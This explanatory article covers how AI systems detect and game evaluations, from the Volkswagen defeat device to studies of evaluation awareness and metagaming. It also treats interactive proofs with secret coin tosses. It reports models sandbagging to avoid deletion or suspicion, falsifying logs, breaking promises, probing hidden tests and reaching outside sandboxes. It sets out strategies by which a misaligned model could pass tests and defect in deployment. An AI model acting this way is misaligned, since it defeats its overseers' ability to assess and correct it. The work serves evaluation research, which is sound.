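# Testing AI systems that predict their testers: private randomness, hidden tester state and adaptive evaluation

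## How a system can pass a test by predicting the tester

A behavioural test puts a system in a set of situations, records what it does, and uses the record to predict what it will do elsewhere. AI developers rely heavily on such tests before they release a model because they cannot yet deduce its behaviour from its design. The tester is the person or program that chooses the questions and scores the answers, and the tested model is the AI system whose behaviour the tester wants to learn. Predictions from the test to ordinary use become unreliable when the tested model can work out something about the test and adjust to it. This problem is older than AI, and its best-documented case involves engine software.

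### The Volkswagen defeat device

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles of model years 2009 to 2016 in the United States with software that cheated on emissions tests, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, a summary by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Regulators measured exhaust on a dynamometer, a fixture that holds the car in place while its wheels turn. The car had to follow a set speed profile, which was public so that any laboratory could repeat the measurement. The standard American profile for city driving lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles.

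In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues reconstructed the device from the firmware of the engine's control computer. When the engine started, the software checked that air pressure and the coolant, fuel and oil temperatures were within certain ranges, which they usually were on the road as well. If so, it assumed a test. It then compared elapsed time and distance with stored pairs of curves. Each pair formed a band, with an upper and a lower bound on how far a car following a particular official test cycle would have travelled by that moment. If the car left a band, the software ruled out the matching cycle for the rest of the trip. Once the car had left every band, the software concluded that it was not in a test and changed the fuel injection and the amount of exhaust gas recirculation. Recirculation lowers emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx) but produces more soot, which loads the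 particulate filter. The number of bands grew over the years from five to ten. Some late versions added a steering check to three of them. If the steering wheel was held more than 20 degrees from centre for about a second, the software treated the car as being on the road, because drivers don't steer on a dynamometer.

The device defaulted to test mode because the regulator would see the car's real emissions if it misclassified a test as a road trip, whereas the opposite error would make the car run clean for a while. According to the plea agreement that Volkswagen signed with the Department of Justice in January 2017, its engineers came to suspect around 2012 that hardware was failing because cars spent too long in test mode on the road. They reversed the default, so that the car started in "street mode" and switched when it recognised a test, and they used the steering angle to improve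 the recognition.

A change of setting exposed the device. Researchers at West Virginia University, commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), measured emissions from three cars on the road. Two of them, both Volkswagens, emitted NOx at up to about 40 times the permitted limit. The measurements revealed a mismatch but not its cause. The California Air Resources Board, the state regulator, ran further tests and asked increasingly specific questions, which Volkswagen's staff answered with false explanations for over a year. The regulators then threatened to withhold certification of the 2016 models, and in August 2015 an employee, against instructions, told them that the cars treated emissions differently on the dynamometer and on the road.

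The EPA had not found the problem itself, and critics had called its procedures predictable (Krisher and Daly, Associated Press, 2015). A week after publicly accusing Volkswagen, the agency told manufacturers by letter that, in addition to the standard cycles, it might test any vehicle with any driving cycle and conditions that could reasonably occur in normal use (EPA, 2015). Fortune (2015) reported that the agency would add road tests to its laboratory tests. An EPA official told Good Morning America, "We aren't going to tell them what these tests are." The new policy combined realistic conditions, secrecy and variation, each of which addresses a different weakness.

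### What a tested model can predict

Volkswagen's engineers knew that the regulator tested cars on a dynamometer, that the result depended on NOx emissions at the tailpipe, and that the car's speed would follow a published curve. An AI model may likewise predict that it is being tested, what is being scored, or which question comes next.

A system that can detect a test can behave well only while the test lasts. When an AI model recognises that it is being tested rather than used, researchers call this evaluation awareness. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites trials by the UK AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time. The cue that switches a system's behaviour, called a trigger, can be trivial. Regulators tested cars with the air conditioning off, so General Motors' Cadillacs of the early 1990s treated air conditioning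 that was on as a sign that no test was under way. Contag and colleagues found a device in the Fiat 500X that relied only on the time since the engine started. After 26 minutes and 40 seconds, when a standard test would normally be over, it cut back the cleaning cycle of the car's NOx catalyst. The remedy is realism, which means removing the differences between test and use that could serve as triggers.

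A system that knows what is being scored can undermine the result even if it has no idea whether it is in a test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated robot hand that human raters were training to grasp an object, but that learned only to appear to grasp it. The tester can respond by concealing unused items, answer keys, scoring rules and the current hypothesis. These are all hidden tester state, meaning anything the tester keeps secret across questions. But the question itself often reveals what is being measured. Volkswagen, for example, did not need leaked information to know that a NOx test measures NOx. Researchers use the term metagaming for a model's reasoning about how it is graded or overseen, beyond the task as presented. This reasoning can be about the scoring as well as about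 whether there is a test.

A system that can predict the next question can prepare an answer to that question alone. Testers can counter this with private randomness, which means making random choices that the tested model cannot see or compute before it answers. Adaptive testers, who choose each question based on earlier answers, also make preparation harder. The California regulators acted like adaptive testers when they sharpened their questions. But adaptivity alone is not enough if the rule for choosing questions is fixed and the model knows it, because the model can then use the rule to predict the next question.

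None of these remedies replaces the others. A random speed profile on the dynamometer would have taken a Volkswagen outside all its stored bands, but a device that monitored only the steering wheel would have kept emissions low under any profile. A road test along a route announced in advance is realistic but still predictable.

The way a model is likely to distort its answers depends on the purpose of the test. A capability test measures what a model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit a flaw in a computer network. A propensity test measures what it tends to do, such as whether it misleads its user when the truth is unwelcome. On a propensity test, the worry is that the model will behave better than usual. On a test of dangerous capabilities, the worry is that it will sandbag, or deliberately underperform. O'Brien describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 worked out the right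 answers to a chemistry test but then submitted a failing score, after coming across a note that high-scoring models would be deleted.

Most of these tests, like the tailpipe measurement, are black-box tests, in which the tester observes only a system's inputs and outputs. Contag and colleagues think it nearly impossible to discover a software defeat device during such a test. The ICCT is more hopeful. *Catching defeat devices*, its report, offers a seven-step method for detecting suspicious calibration changes by testing the vehicle alone. The two positions are compatible if the tester is free to vary the conditions, which a standard emissions test does not allow.

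### The test as a game

Kovařík and colleagues treat testing as a game between an evaluator and an AI that may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. The evaluator, who does not know whether the model is misaligned, first tests one copy, which either complies or defects. After seeing the result, the evaluator decides whether to deploy the model. If it is deployed, a second copy acts in the real world, where it can also comply or defect. The second copy does not remember the test, and if the evaluator has designed the test well, neither copy can tell whether it is being tested or deployed, so the model must use the same strategy in both situations.

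Describing a system as having aims and making choices is a convenience. The analysis requires only that the system behave as if it reasoned strategically, as the engine software did. Evolution can also produce this behavior. Kovařík and colleagues mention digital organisms under selection against fast replication, which evolved to replicate slowly in test episodes and fast in all others.

Their worked example is a coding assistant. A company runs 1,000 tests, deploys the assistant only if it produces no deliberately insecure code in any of them, and then uses it 10,000 times. Before testing, the company thinks the assistant is as likely to be misaligned as not. Suppose first that a misaligned model would write such code on a fixed 1 per cent of inputs, whether or not it was being tested. It would pass all the tests with probability 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, so a clean record would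 be very reassuring.

The reassurance disappears if the model can tell tests from use, because it can then comply in all 1,000 tests and defect in all 10,000 uses. More tests would not help, and a clean record is no evidence of how the model will behave once deployed. The tests still provide some evidence of ability, since a model that writes secure code in a test has shown that it can. But they can't set an upper bound on ability, because a model that scores poorly may have sandbagged.

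Now suppose that tests and use look identical to the model. It has to settle on a single probability p of defecting on any input. Assume that it gains 1 from each defection in deployment, and nothing from compliance or from being kept out of use. Its expected gain is then

(1 − p)^1000 × p × 10,000,

which is the chance of getting through the tests times the number of defections afterwards. The product is largest at p = 1/1001. Such a model has about a 37 per cent chance of passing, and if it passes it defects about ten times in 10,000 uses. Testing has therefore done two jobs, since it catches the misaligned model more often than not and also holds down the damage from one that slips through. The general formula in the paper has a further consequence. If the model gains even a thousandth as much from complying in deployment as from defecting there, its best p is zero.

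Between these extremes, suppose most inputs give the model no evidence about whether it is being tested, but a few prove that it is deployed. A misaligned model may then do best to comply on every ambiguous input and defect only when it sees proof. If one use in a hundred contains such proof, the model defects about 100 times in 10,000 uses, and no number of tests will catch it. If the revealing signs appear in tests instead, an input without one is probably real use, and the model may do best to defect there. It can then mistake a test for real use, so additional tests raise the chance of catching it. The realism of the average test therefore matters less to the tester than whether deployment ever contains something that a test could not.

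Kovařík and colleagues also consider an AI that can "pretend", that is, take whatever action best serves its aims without any risk of detection. Given that option, a misaligned AI never really complies, and the test is only as good as the evaluator's ability to recognize harm, as in the robot hand example. They warn against relying too heavily on such simple models, and in particular against concluding from the case of identical-looking inputs that a large enough test set can make the harm arbitrarily small.

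### Random questions and random checks

The value of an unforeseen question is easy to calculate. Suppose a bank holds 1,000 items, and a model has prepared 100 of them and can answer no others. If the tester publishes those 100 as the test, the model passes with certainty and looks exactly like a model that knows the whole bank. If the tester instead draws ten items at random from the full bank, once the preparation is over, and requires ten correct answers, each draw hits a prepared item with probability 1/10. All ten do so with probability (1/10)^10, or 1 in 10^10. (Without repeated items the chance is a little smaller still, about 1 in 15 billion.)

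In an interactive proof, an untrusted prover makes a claim and a verifier checks it by asking questions. The proof is complete if an honest prover passes with high probability, and sound if a dishonest one passes only with low probability. Both tests are complete, because a model that knows all 1,000 items passes either one, but only the random test is sound.

The figure of 1 in 10^10 depends heavily on the assumptions. With four-option questions, where a blind guess succeeds a quarter of the time, it becomes about 1 in 76,000. A model that has prepared 900 of the items passes 35 per cent of the time, and the tester needs 44 draws to bring that below 1 per cent. If a model misbehaves on just one item in the thousand, ten draws will miss it 99 per cent of the time. This is a problem for propensity tests, because random sampling is poor at finding rare misconduct, even though it is good at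 exposing broad ignorance.

Where a tester cannot check everything, it may still be able to make cheating a bad bet. This is the subject of inspection games. Let g be the gain from cheating on one occasion, q the chance of a check, and F the penalty if a check finds the cheating, as it always does in the simplest version. Random checks deter when

q × F > g.

If the tester checks one occasion in twenty, the penalty for cheating must be more than twenty times the gain. The tester must also commit to checking. If checks cost money and everyone complies, the tester is tempted to stop, and if it does, cheating becomes worthwhile again.

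Contag and colleagues observe that the weakness of black-box testing forces regulators to rely on heavy fines (F). Volkswagen agreed to a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and civil payments of $1.5 billion, or roughly $7,300 for each of the 590,000 vehicles. For a manufacturer that put its chance of exposure at one in twenty, the expected penalty would have been about $360 a car. According to the plea agreement, a Volkswagen task force briefed a supervisor in April 2014 on the possible fines per vehicle, and supervisors continued to conceal the device. By then the cars were on the road and the choice was whether to confess, so this is weak evidence about whether fines deter manufacturers from cheating in the first place. For an AI model, the closest equivalent to a fine is retraining or a refusal to deploy, which deters only to the extent that the prospect affects what the model does.

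Both calculations assume that the party under test cannot recognise a check. The model in the example failed because it could not answer 900 of the items. A model that can give the desired answer to all 1,000, but does so only when it detects a test, is certain to pass whichever ten the tester draws. In the inspection game, q must be the chance of a check given everything the inspected party can observe when it acts. For a car that reads its own steering angle, that chance is close to one on the dynamometer, where it runs clean, and close to zero on the road, where it runs dirty. Because the chance of a check on the road is so low, a larger fine makes almost no difference.

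## OpenAI's experiments on what models believe about their graders

A language model can judge whether it is being tested only from the text in front of it and what it learned in training, whereas a Volkswagen could read its steering angle from a sensor. Researchers therefore need experiments to find out how well a model can distinguish a test from ordinary work, and whether it then behaves differently. OpenAI published three such studies in 2026, two of them with Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. The studies examine how models reason about a grader, the automated process that scores their outputs in training or in a test.

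### Metagaming in the training of o3

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, compared checkpoints, or saved copies, of OpenAI's o3 from part of its reinforcement learning (RL). o3 is a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers. In RL, the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The checkpoints came from a stretch of RL that aimed to improve capabilities, before any safety training.

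The term metagaming comes from tabletop games, where players sometimes use knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests, the instructions told the model not to use code for intermediate calculations. A late checkpoint reasoned that there was no penalty for using code, and it followed the instruction only because it reasoned that an observer would see the code run.

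A model can metagame without having decided whether it is in a test, in training or in use, and o3 often treated those words as interchangeable. A model can also recognise a test but be wrong about the grader. For example, in a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions, it might conclude that the grader rewards obedience.

An automated monitor read the chains of thought and marked those that contained metagaming. This was hard because the model's vocabulary drifted. Words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare at the start of the run, but later became more common and referred more often to some overseer outside the story in the prompt. The researchers noticed this only after a lot of reading by hand. In five of the tests, the model used the name "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". The name apparently came from the safety organisation Redwood Research, and the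 model used it loosely for matters to do with deception or evaluation.

Over this stretch of training, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was probably in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although the training included no alignment tasks. On difficult engineering problems, the share stayed at zero. Metagaming in the wider sense rose on both kinds of task. It also rose in a test called Log Falsification, where the model can falsify a log of excessive readings to avoid a penalty. The length of the reasoning in that test stayed about the same, so longer reasoning alone does not explain the increase.

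The increase depended on the model's incentives. In both versions of a question-and-answer test for sandbagging, the model was told that it was being evaluated. In one version, a score above a threshold would block the model's deployment, and in the other, a score below the same threshold would. Reasoning about the evaluation increased over training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to do badly. Better recognition of evaluations can't explain this difference, since the model was told about the evaluation in both versions.

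Increases in metagaming did not reliably come with better or worse behavior. In one test, the model had to fill in a survey in private and then give a copy to a safety board, which would refuse to upgrade it if the answers showed too much desire for power. Over the run, the model considered more and more things that the test might reward, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start.

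o3 is an old model by now, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya report the same rise in more recent training runs at OpenAI, and other developers' models have shown similar behaviour. A review of the evidence by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, includes a case from Anthropic. One of its Mythos models gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then handed in a deliberately worse solution, on the reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a secret set of tests, as the evaluation organisation METR found before the model's release.

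### Why the written reasoning can disappear

After the RL run, OpenAI gave o3 safety training. On a test with an impossible programming task, where the model can falsely claim success, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1 per cent of samples in the late checkpoint to 58.3 per cent in the deployed model. On the sandbagging test, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent and misbehaviour from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent. On Log Falsification, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent and misbehaviour from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent.

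The result on Log Falsification may be a real success, in which the model learned to keep honest logs for the reasons its developers intended. Or the model may still act on its expectations about the grader but no longer write them down. Safety training does not easily separate the two, because a model that keeps an honest log because it expects a check earns the same reward as one that would keep it honest anyway. If a metagaming model guesses wrongly what the grader wants and loses reward, the smallest correction is to change that guess, which leaves the habit of guessing in place. The model can also use a conclusion about its grader without writing it out.

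Training directly against the written reasoning could make matters worse, because it rewards the model for hiding the reasoning as much as for dropping it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya therefore want to use current models, which still write down much of this reasoning, to check whether other detection methods work. Written metagaming is rare in everyday use. OpenAI's reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, its programming agent, and in about 0.03 per cent of model turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The two rates aren't comparable because they come from different models.

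### Teaching two copies of a model opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues change what a model believes about its grader and measure whether its behaviour changes to match, rather than relying on its written reasoning. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on such beliefs, where a belief is something the model acts on as if it were true. A reward-seeking model behaves differently from one that simply does what the developer wants only when the grader rewards something other than what the developer wants.

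The obvious way to create a conflict between the user's request and what the grader rewards is to describe it in the prompt, and this sometimes works. A user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, while a seemingly stray block of data indicated that a grader was rewarding even ones. The model answered 4. In other transcripts, models concluded that the conflict was a test and sided with the user because they expected the real grader to reward that. A reward-seeking model that reasons this way gives the same answer as a well-behaved one.

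The researchers therefore train the belief into the model. To test whether a programming model follows its grader's preferences or its users', for example, they write a description of a fictional world in which the grader gives higher marks for list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, and another in which users prefer the longer "for-loop". A language model breaks each description into separate facts and expands these into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. The researchers then train one copy of the model on both sets, about 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in total. The documents describe what the grader and the users prefer but never how an AI model responded, because the model might then just imitate the response.

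A second copy of the same model learns the reverse, that the grader likes loops and the users like comprehensions. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each one writes comprehensions. The measure is

gap = R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions),

where R is the rate of comprehensions. If the rates were 80 and 30 per cent, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both sides would have a gap of zero, and one that sided with its users would have a negative gap.

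The method requires teaching a model the preferences of two opposing parties. In early trials, the researchers taught models the preferences of only one party, and the method failed. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, was given documents saying that EU law required comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership must support EU law and began to write comprehensions. The researchers call this belief transfer. Similarly, a model that learns only that graders like comprehensions may infer that users like them too, and write them for the users' sake. Documents saying that users dislike comprehensions block that inference.

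OpenAI applied the method to checkpoints from the same o3 run, using three questions of programming style with no right answer. The experiments set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. On average across 14 programming tests, the models sided increasingly with the grader as RL went on. In comparisons that left the grader out, such as users against leadership, the gap changed comparatively little. Training had thus made the model more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to any authority mentioned in the documents.

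### Keeping a promise when the grader rewards honesty

OpenAI then tested honesty with Broken Promises Coding, in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then finds that it can't complete its task without it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had learned the reverse. With a late checkpoint, the first copy broke its promise 87 per cent of the time and the second 9 per cent. With an early checkpoint, the rates were 40 and 24 per cent. The researchers prefer to compare odds when rates are near 0 or 100 per cent. The first copy's odds of breaking its promise were about 68 times the second's with the late checkpoint and about twice the second's with the early one.

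The late checkpoint already broke its promises at close to the 87 per cent rate before it had read any of the documents, so the main change was the drop to 9 per cent after it learned that the grader rewards honesty. A test that revealed it was scoring honesty could have much the same effect, and this checkpoint would then look far more honest than it normally is. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, reports the same pattern on Log Falsification.

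*Measuring Reward Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, describes a check of the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. One was trained to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified the party each version was trained to please. The result was weakest for the version trained to please users, which the summary attributes to the original model's leaning towards graders. The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tasks for reward. On one of the style features, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, which had picked up the cheating less strongly, the gap was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

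The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures of 9 and 87 per cent do not describe the model that OpenAI released. The tests were nearly all about programming, where graders play a large part in training. The two sets of documents may also differ in some unnoticed way that favours one side. On some tests the models seldom recalled what they had learned, which would tend to make the measured gap too small. In a reply to a reader on LessWrong, one of the authors doubted that fake documents would keep working with more capable models, which may notice that the documents do not fit with everything else they have learned. The method works only as long as the tester can keep the model from discovering that the documents are false.

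### Models that guess the wrong aim

A model's beliefs about its grader can also make the model look worse in a test than it is in use. Two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, published evidence of this on 3 November 2026. The figures below come from the news site Infobae. OpenAI's post on how it measures alignment gives the direction of the result and the proposed explanation, but no numbers.

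Hsu and Arnesen compared six models' behaviour in a safety test called "Respecting warnings" with their behaviour in similar situations from anonymised Codex records. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Mentions of being tested were also far more common in the test, occurring 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent in real use.

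These models behaved worse when they recognised that they were being tested. OpenAI calls this somewhat surprising, since one would expect them to behave better. The Volkswagen software behaved better under test, and so does the misaligned model in most theoretical accounts.

A likely reason is that many of them mistook its purpose. The success rate was 46.1 per cent over all attempts, but it was 61.3 per cent when a model's reasoning correctly identified the aim as respecting warnings, and only 22.8 per cent when it took the aim to be resisting prompt injection. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or a file. A model should ignore planted instructions but heed genuine warnings, so a model that mistakes the warning for a planted instruction will fail the test by doing what it thinks the tester wants.

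The researchers note that the comparison with real use is only approximate. If the test's warnings were less clear than those in the Codex records, or if ignoring them was more tempting, models would do worse in the test whatever they believed about it. Comparing right and wrong guesses within the test avoids this problem. But the researchers did not assign the guesses, and some warnings may have looked more suspicious than others, which could have led to both the wrong guesses and the failures. To find out whether the guesses themselves cause failures, researchers would have to give models different beliefs about the aim of the same test case, much as Højmark and colleagues did with beliefs about the grader.

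Six models are also a small sample, and OpenAI describes the finding as applying to models with high rates of metagaming. OpenAI adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. The test was therefore of some use for ranking models, even though it was wrong about how often each would ignore a warning. OpenAI also relies on fixed tests of this kind for its newest models. The system cards, or safety reports, for GPT-6.2 include tests for agents that bypass explicit refusals and agents that mislead users about obstacles, among other failures. The post gives no figures for how often GPT-6.2 recognised these tests, but OpenAI warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as a test.

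### Changing whether a model thinks it is in a test

Researchers have also altered models' awareness of being tested. In 2025 Anthropic identified patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content and suppressed them, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. The model then mentioned being tested much less often and sometimes misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so its good results were only partly due to recognising the tests. Anthropic saw no sign that the model was trying to fool anyone, and suggested that recognising a test may make ethical principles more salient to the model. Even then, the test would be a poor guide to behaviour in situations that do not look like tests. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research similarly reported in a 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*,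 that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it.

A simpler experiment followed in November 2026, soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a honeypot, a scenario that tempts a model to cheat, and added one sentence to the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7 per cent of attempts with the sentence and 34 per cent without it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rates were 53 and 57 per cent.

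The author calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days and used a single scenario, with the sentence that had seemed most telling in earlier experiments. After a reader's comment, the author also withdrew the post's original title, which called the model paranoid. Even so, the contrast between the two versions is striking, because both were given the same scenario and sentence. The sentence reveals both that there is a test and that the test is about behaviour, so the experiment does not show which of these mattered. Given Hsu and Arnesen's figures, a useful follow-up would be to try a sentence that announces a benchmark of something else, such as programming speed.

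Some of peralice's other results fit the idea that Fable 5.2 behaves well mainly in scenarios that look like traps. On a set of honeypots, it cheated about 10 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 30 per cent for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But it exploited a scoring flaw in an ordinary programming benchmark task. This was only one task, and peralice had raised the target score to make an honest solution harder.

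Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, raise the same doubt on a larger scale. Anthropic ran the model through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed computing environment that the model is not supposed to leave. The model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But it also said more often than any other recent Claude model that it suspected a test, and Anthropic thinks this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The drop could mean that the model respects boundaries better, that it is better at spotting this kind of test, or both.

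### What verbalised awareness can and cannot measure

Most of these figures depend on what models write about being tested. These statements are a reasonable guide to trends if the model family, the tests and the monitor stay the same. They can also show what a model thinks a test is about, which a yes-or-no measure of awareness would miss. Hsu and Arnesen's explanation depends on this kind of evidence.

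A low rate of written reasoning about graders is much harder to interpret, because models act on beliefs about graders without writing them down. In tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent, so at least 7 per cent of transcripts contained the action without the reasoning. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

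*The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, an individual researcher's project, covers 32,170 runs. Six models from four developers refused requests 7.5 to 13 percentage points more often when the prompt came from an evaluation than when it resembled ordinary use. Features of the prompt predicted these shifts more reliably than any mention of being tested in the models' reasoning. But evaluation prompts may also ask for more dangerous things, which would raise refusals even in a model that didn't recognize the test.

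A high rate of metagaming does not show that awareness of the test changed a model's behaviour. Metagaming increased in o3 while its conduct in the survey test stayed about the same, and a model may remark that a task looks like a test without acting any differently. Anthropic has tried to measure the effect more directly. An investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how strongly awareness of the test shaped what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

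Those last two scores are almost equal, yet Mythos 5.1 reached outside the sandbox in 21 per cent of scenarios and Opus 5.5 in 3.3 per cent. The comparison is rough because the sandbox scenarios and the scored transcripts come from different tests, but it suggests that the score alone is a poor guide to how a model behaves. cheema objects that Anthropic reports how often awareness shaped a choice without estimating whether it made the choice better or worse, or by how much. Awareness seems to have made Sonnet 4.5 behave better, but the models in Hsu and Arnesen's study did worse when they misjudged the test's aim, so a tester who knows only that a model recognised the test can't tell whether to adjust its score up or down.

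## A test built on a secret coin toss: the graph non-isomorphism proof

A tester who can't find out what a model believes about a test can try to design the test so that those beliefs make no difference. The standard example comes from the theory of interactive proofs. The verifier keeps only the result of its coin toss secret. The prover may know that it is being tested, what the test is for and exactly how the verifier chooses its questions.

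### The protocol

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson presented the protocol in *Proofs that yield nothing but their validity* (1991). It concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other.

Take two graphs whose points carry the numbers 1 to 6. In the graph G0, the lines form a single ring: 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5, 5–6 and 6–1. In G1, they form two separate triangles: 1–2, 2–3 and 3–1, and 4–5, 5–6 and 6–4. Both graphs have six points and six lines, and two lines meet at every point. But no relabelling turns a ring of six into two triangles, so the graphs are not isomorphic. This is what the prover claims, and the verifier tests the claim in rounds:

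1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin. Heads selects G0 and tails selects G1.
2. It relabels the points of the selected graph at random and sends the new list of lines to the prover.
3. The prover answers "G0" or "G1".
4. If the answer is wrong, the verifier rejects the claim. If it is right, the verifier starts another round with a new coin and a new relabelling, and it accepts the claim after k right answers.

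Suppose the prover receives the list 1–4, 2–3, 2–5, 1–6, 3–5, 4–6. The lines 1–4, 4–6 and 1–6 form a triangle, so the verifier must have started from G1. A prover that can tell the two graphs apart answers correctly every time, which makes the protocol complete.

Now suppose the claim is false, because G1 is really another ring: 1–3, 3–5, 5–2, 2–4, 4–6 and 6–1. Six numbered points can form 60 different rings. A random relabelling of G0 produces each of them with probability 1/60, and so does a random relabelling of G1. Whatever list the prover receives, the probability that the coin landed heads is therefore

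(1/2 × 1/60) / (1/2 × 1/60 + 1/2 × 1/60) = 1/2.

Any answer is right with probability 1/2, even if the prover has unlimited computing power, because the list contains no information about the coin toss. Each round uses a new coin toss, so the prover passes all k rounds with probability 2^-k. For 20 rounds, this is 1 in 1,048,576.

With six points, anyone can check the claim by eye, but larger graphs are harder. To prove that two graphs are isomorphic, it is enough to write down the relabelling that turns one into the other. Proving non-isomorphism in the same way would require showing that every relabelling fails, as Kolli and Anand (2026) explain in *Lecture 10*, notes from a course at MIT. Twenty points have about 2.4 × 10^18 relabellings. No one knows a short written proof of non-isomorphism that works for all graphs, so Goldreich and colleagues found it interesting that an interactive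 proof exists at all.

The verifier starts from the answer and makes the question by shuffling, which is easy, so it can mark answers that it couldn't have worked out itself. This is useful to anyone testing a system more capable than they are.

A rejection is much less informative than a pass. Kolli and Anand point out that it shows only that the prover failed to convince the verifier, and the claim may still be true. The prover may be too weak to tell the graphs apart, or it may be sandbagging by answering at random. (Answering wrongly every time would give it away, since 20 wrong answers in a row are as unlikely by chance as 20 right ones.)

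### A prover that foresees some of the coins

The figure of 2^-k holds when the prover has no information about the coins. If the prover can guess each coin correctly with probability p, independently in each round, for example because the verifier uses a poor random number generator, then a prover with a false claim passes all k rounds with probability p^k.

| Chance of naming each coin (p) | Chance of passing 20 rounds | Rounds needed for 1 in a million |
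|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10^-6 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 4 × 10^-5 | 28 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 132 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 1,375 |

If the leak is small, the verifier needs only a few more rounds. Even at p = 0.9, where 20 rounds give almost no security, 132 rounds give as much protection as 20 rounds would without a leak. The verifier needs only a rough upper limit on p to know how many rounds to run.

This works only if the prover's successes are independent. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the prover has obtained the results of all the coin tosses in advance, and that otherwise it knows nothing about them. It then passes at least 10 per cent of the time, however many rounds the verifier adds, even though its average accuracy on each toss is only 55 per cent, lower than in the case of p = 0.6. A leaked set of test questions poses the same kind of risk, because a model that has seen one answer has probably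 seen them all.

### A verifier without coins

Interaction is useless if the verifier tosses no coins. Such a verifier follows a fixed program, so a prover that knows the program can work out every question and simulate the whole conversation alone (Gozon and Tian, 2026, *Lecture 12*, from the same MIT course).

The prover can then write down the conversation and give it to the verifier, which checks that each question is the one its program would have asked and that the program would have accepted at the end. The transcript is therefore a written proof, so an interactive proof with a deterministic verifier, one that tosses no coins, can establish only claims in NP. NP is the class of claims with a written proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the claim's length. This limit applies even if the verifier adapts its questions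 to the prover's answers.

In such a test, a sufficiently powerful prover can also get a given false claim accepted either every time or never, depending on whether any sequence of answers makes the program accept it. Adding coin tosses expands the provable claims from NP to a class called PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

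Predictable tests can still be very good. To prove that a large number is the product of two primes, a prover can send the two primes for the verifier to check, and the check works even if the prover expects it. Prediction is a problem when the questions only sample what the prover should be able to do, as with the bank of 1,000 items.

### Coins that the prover may see

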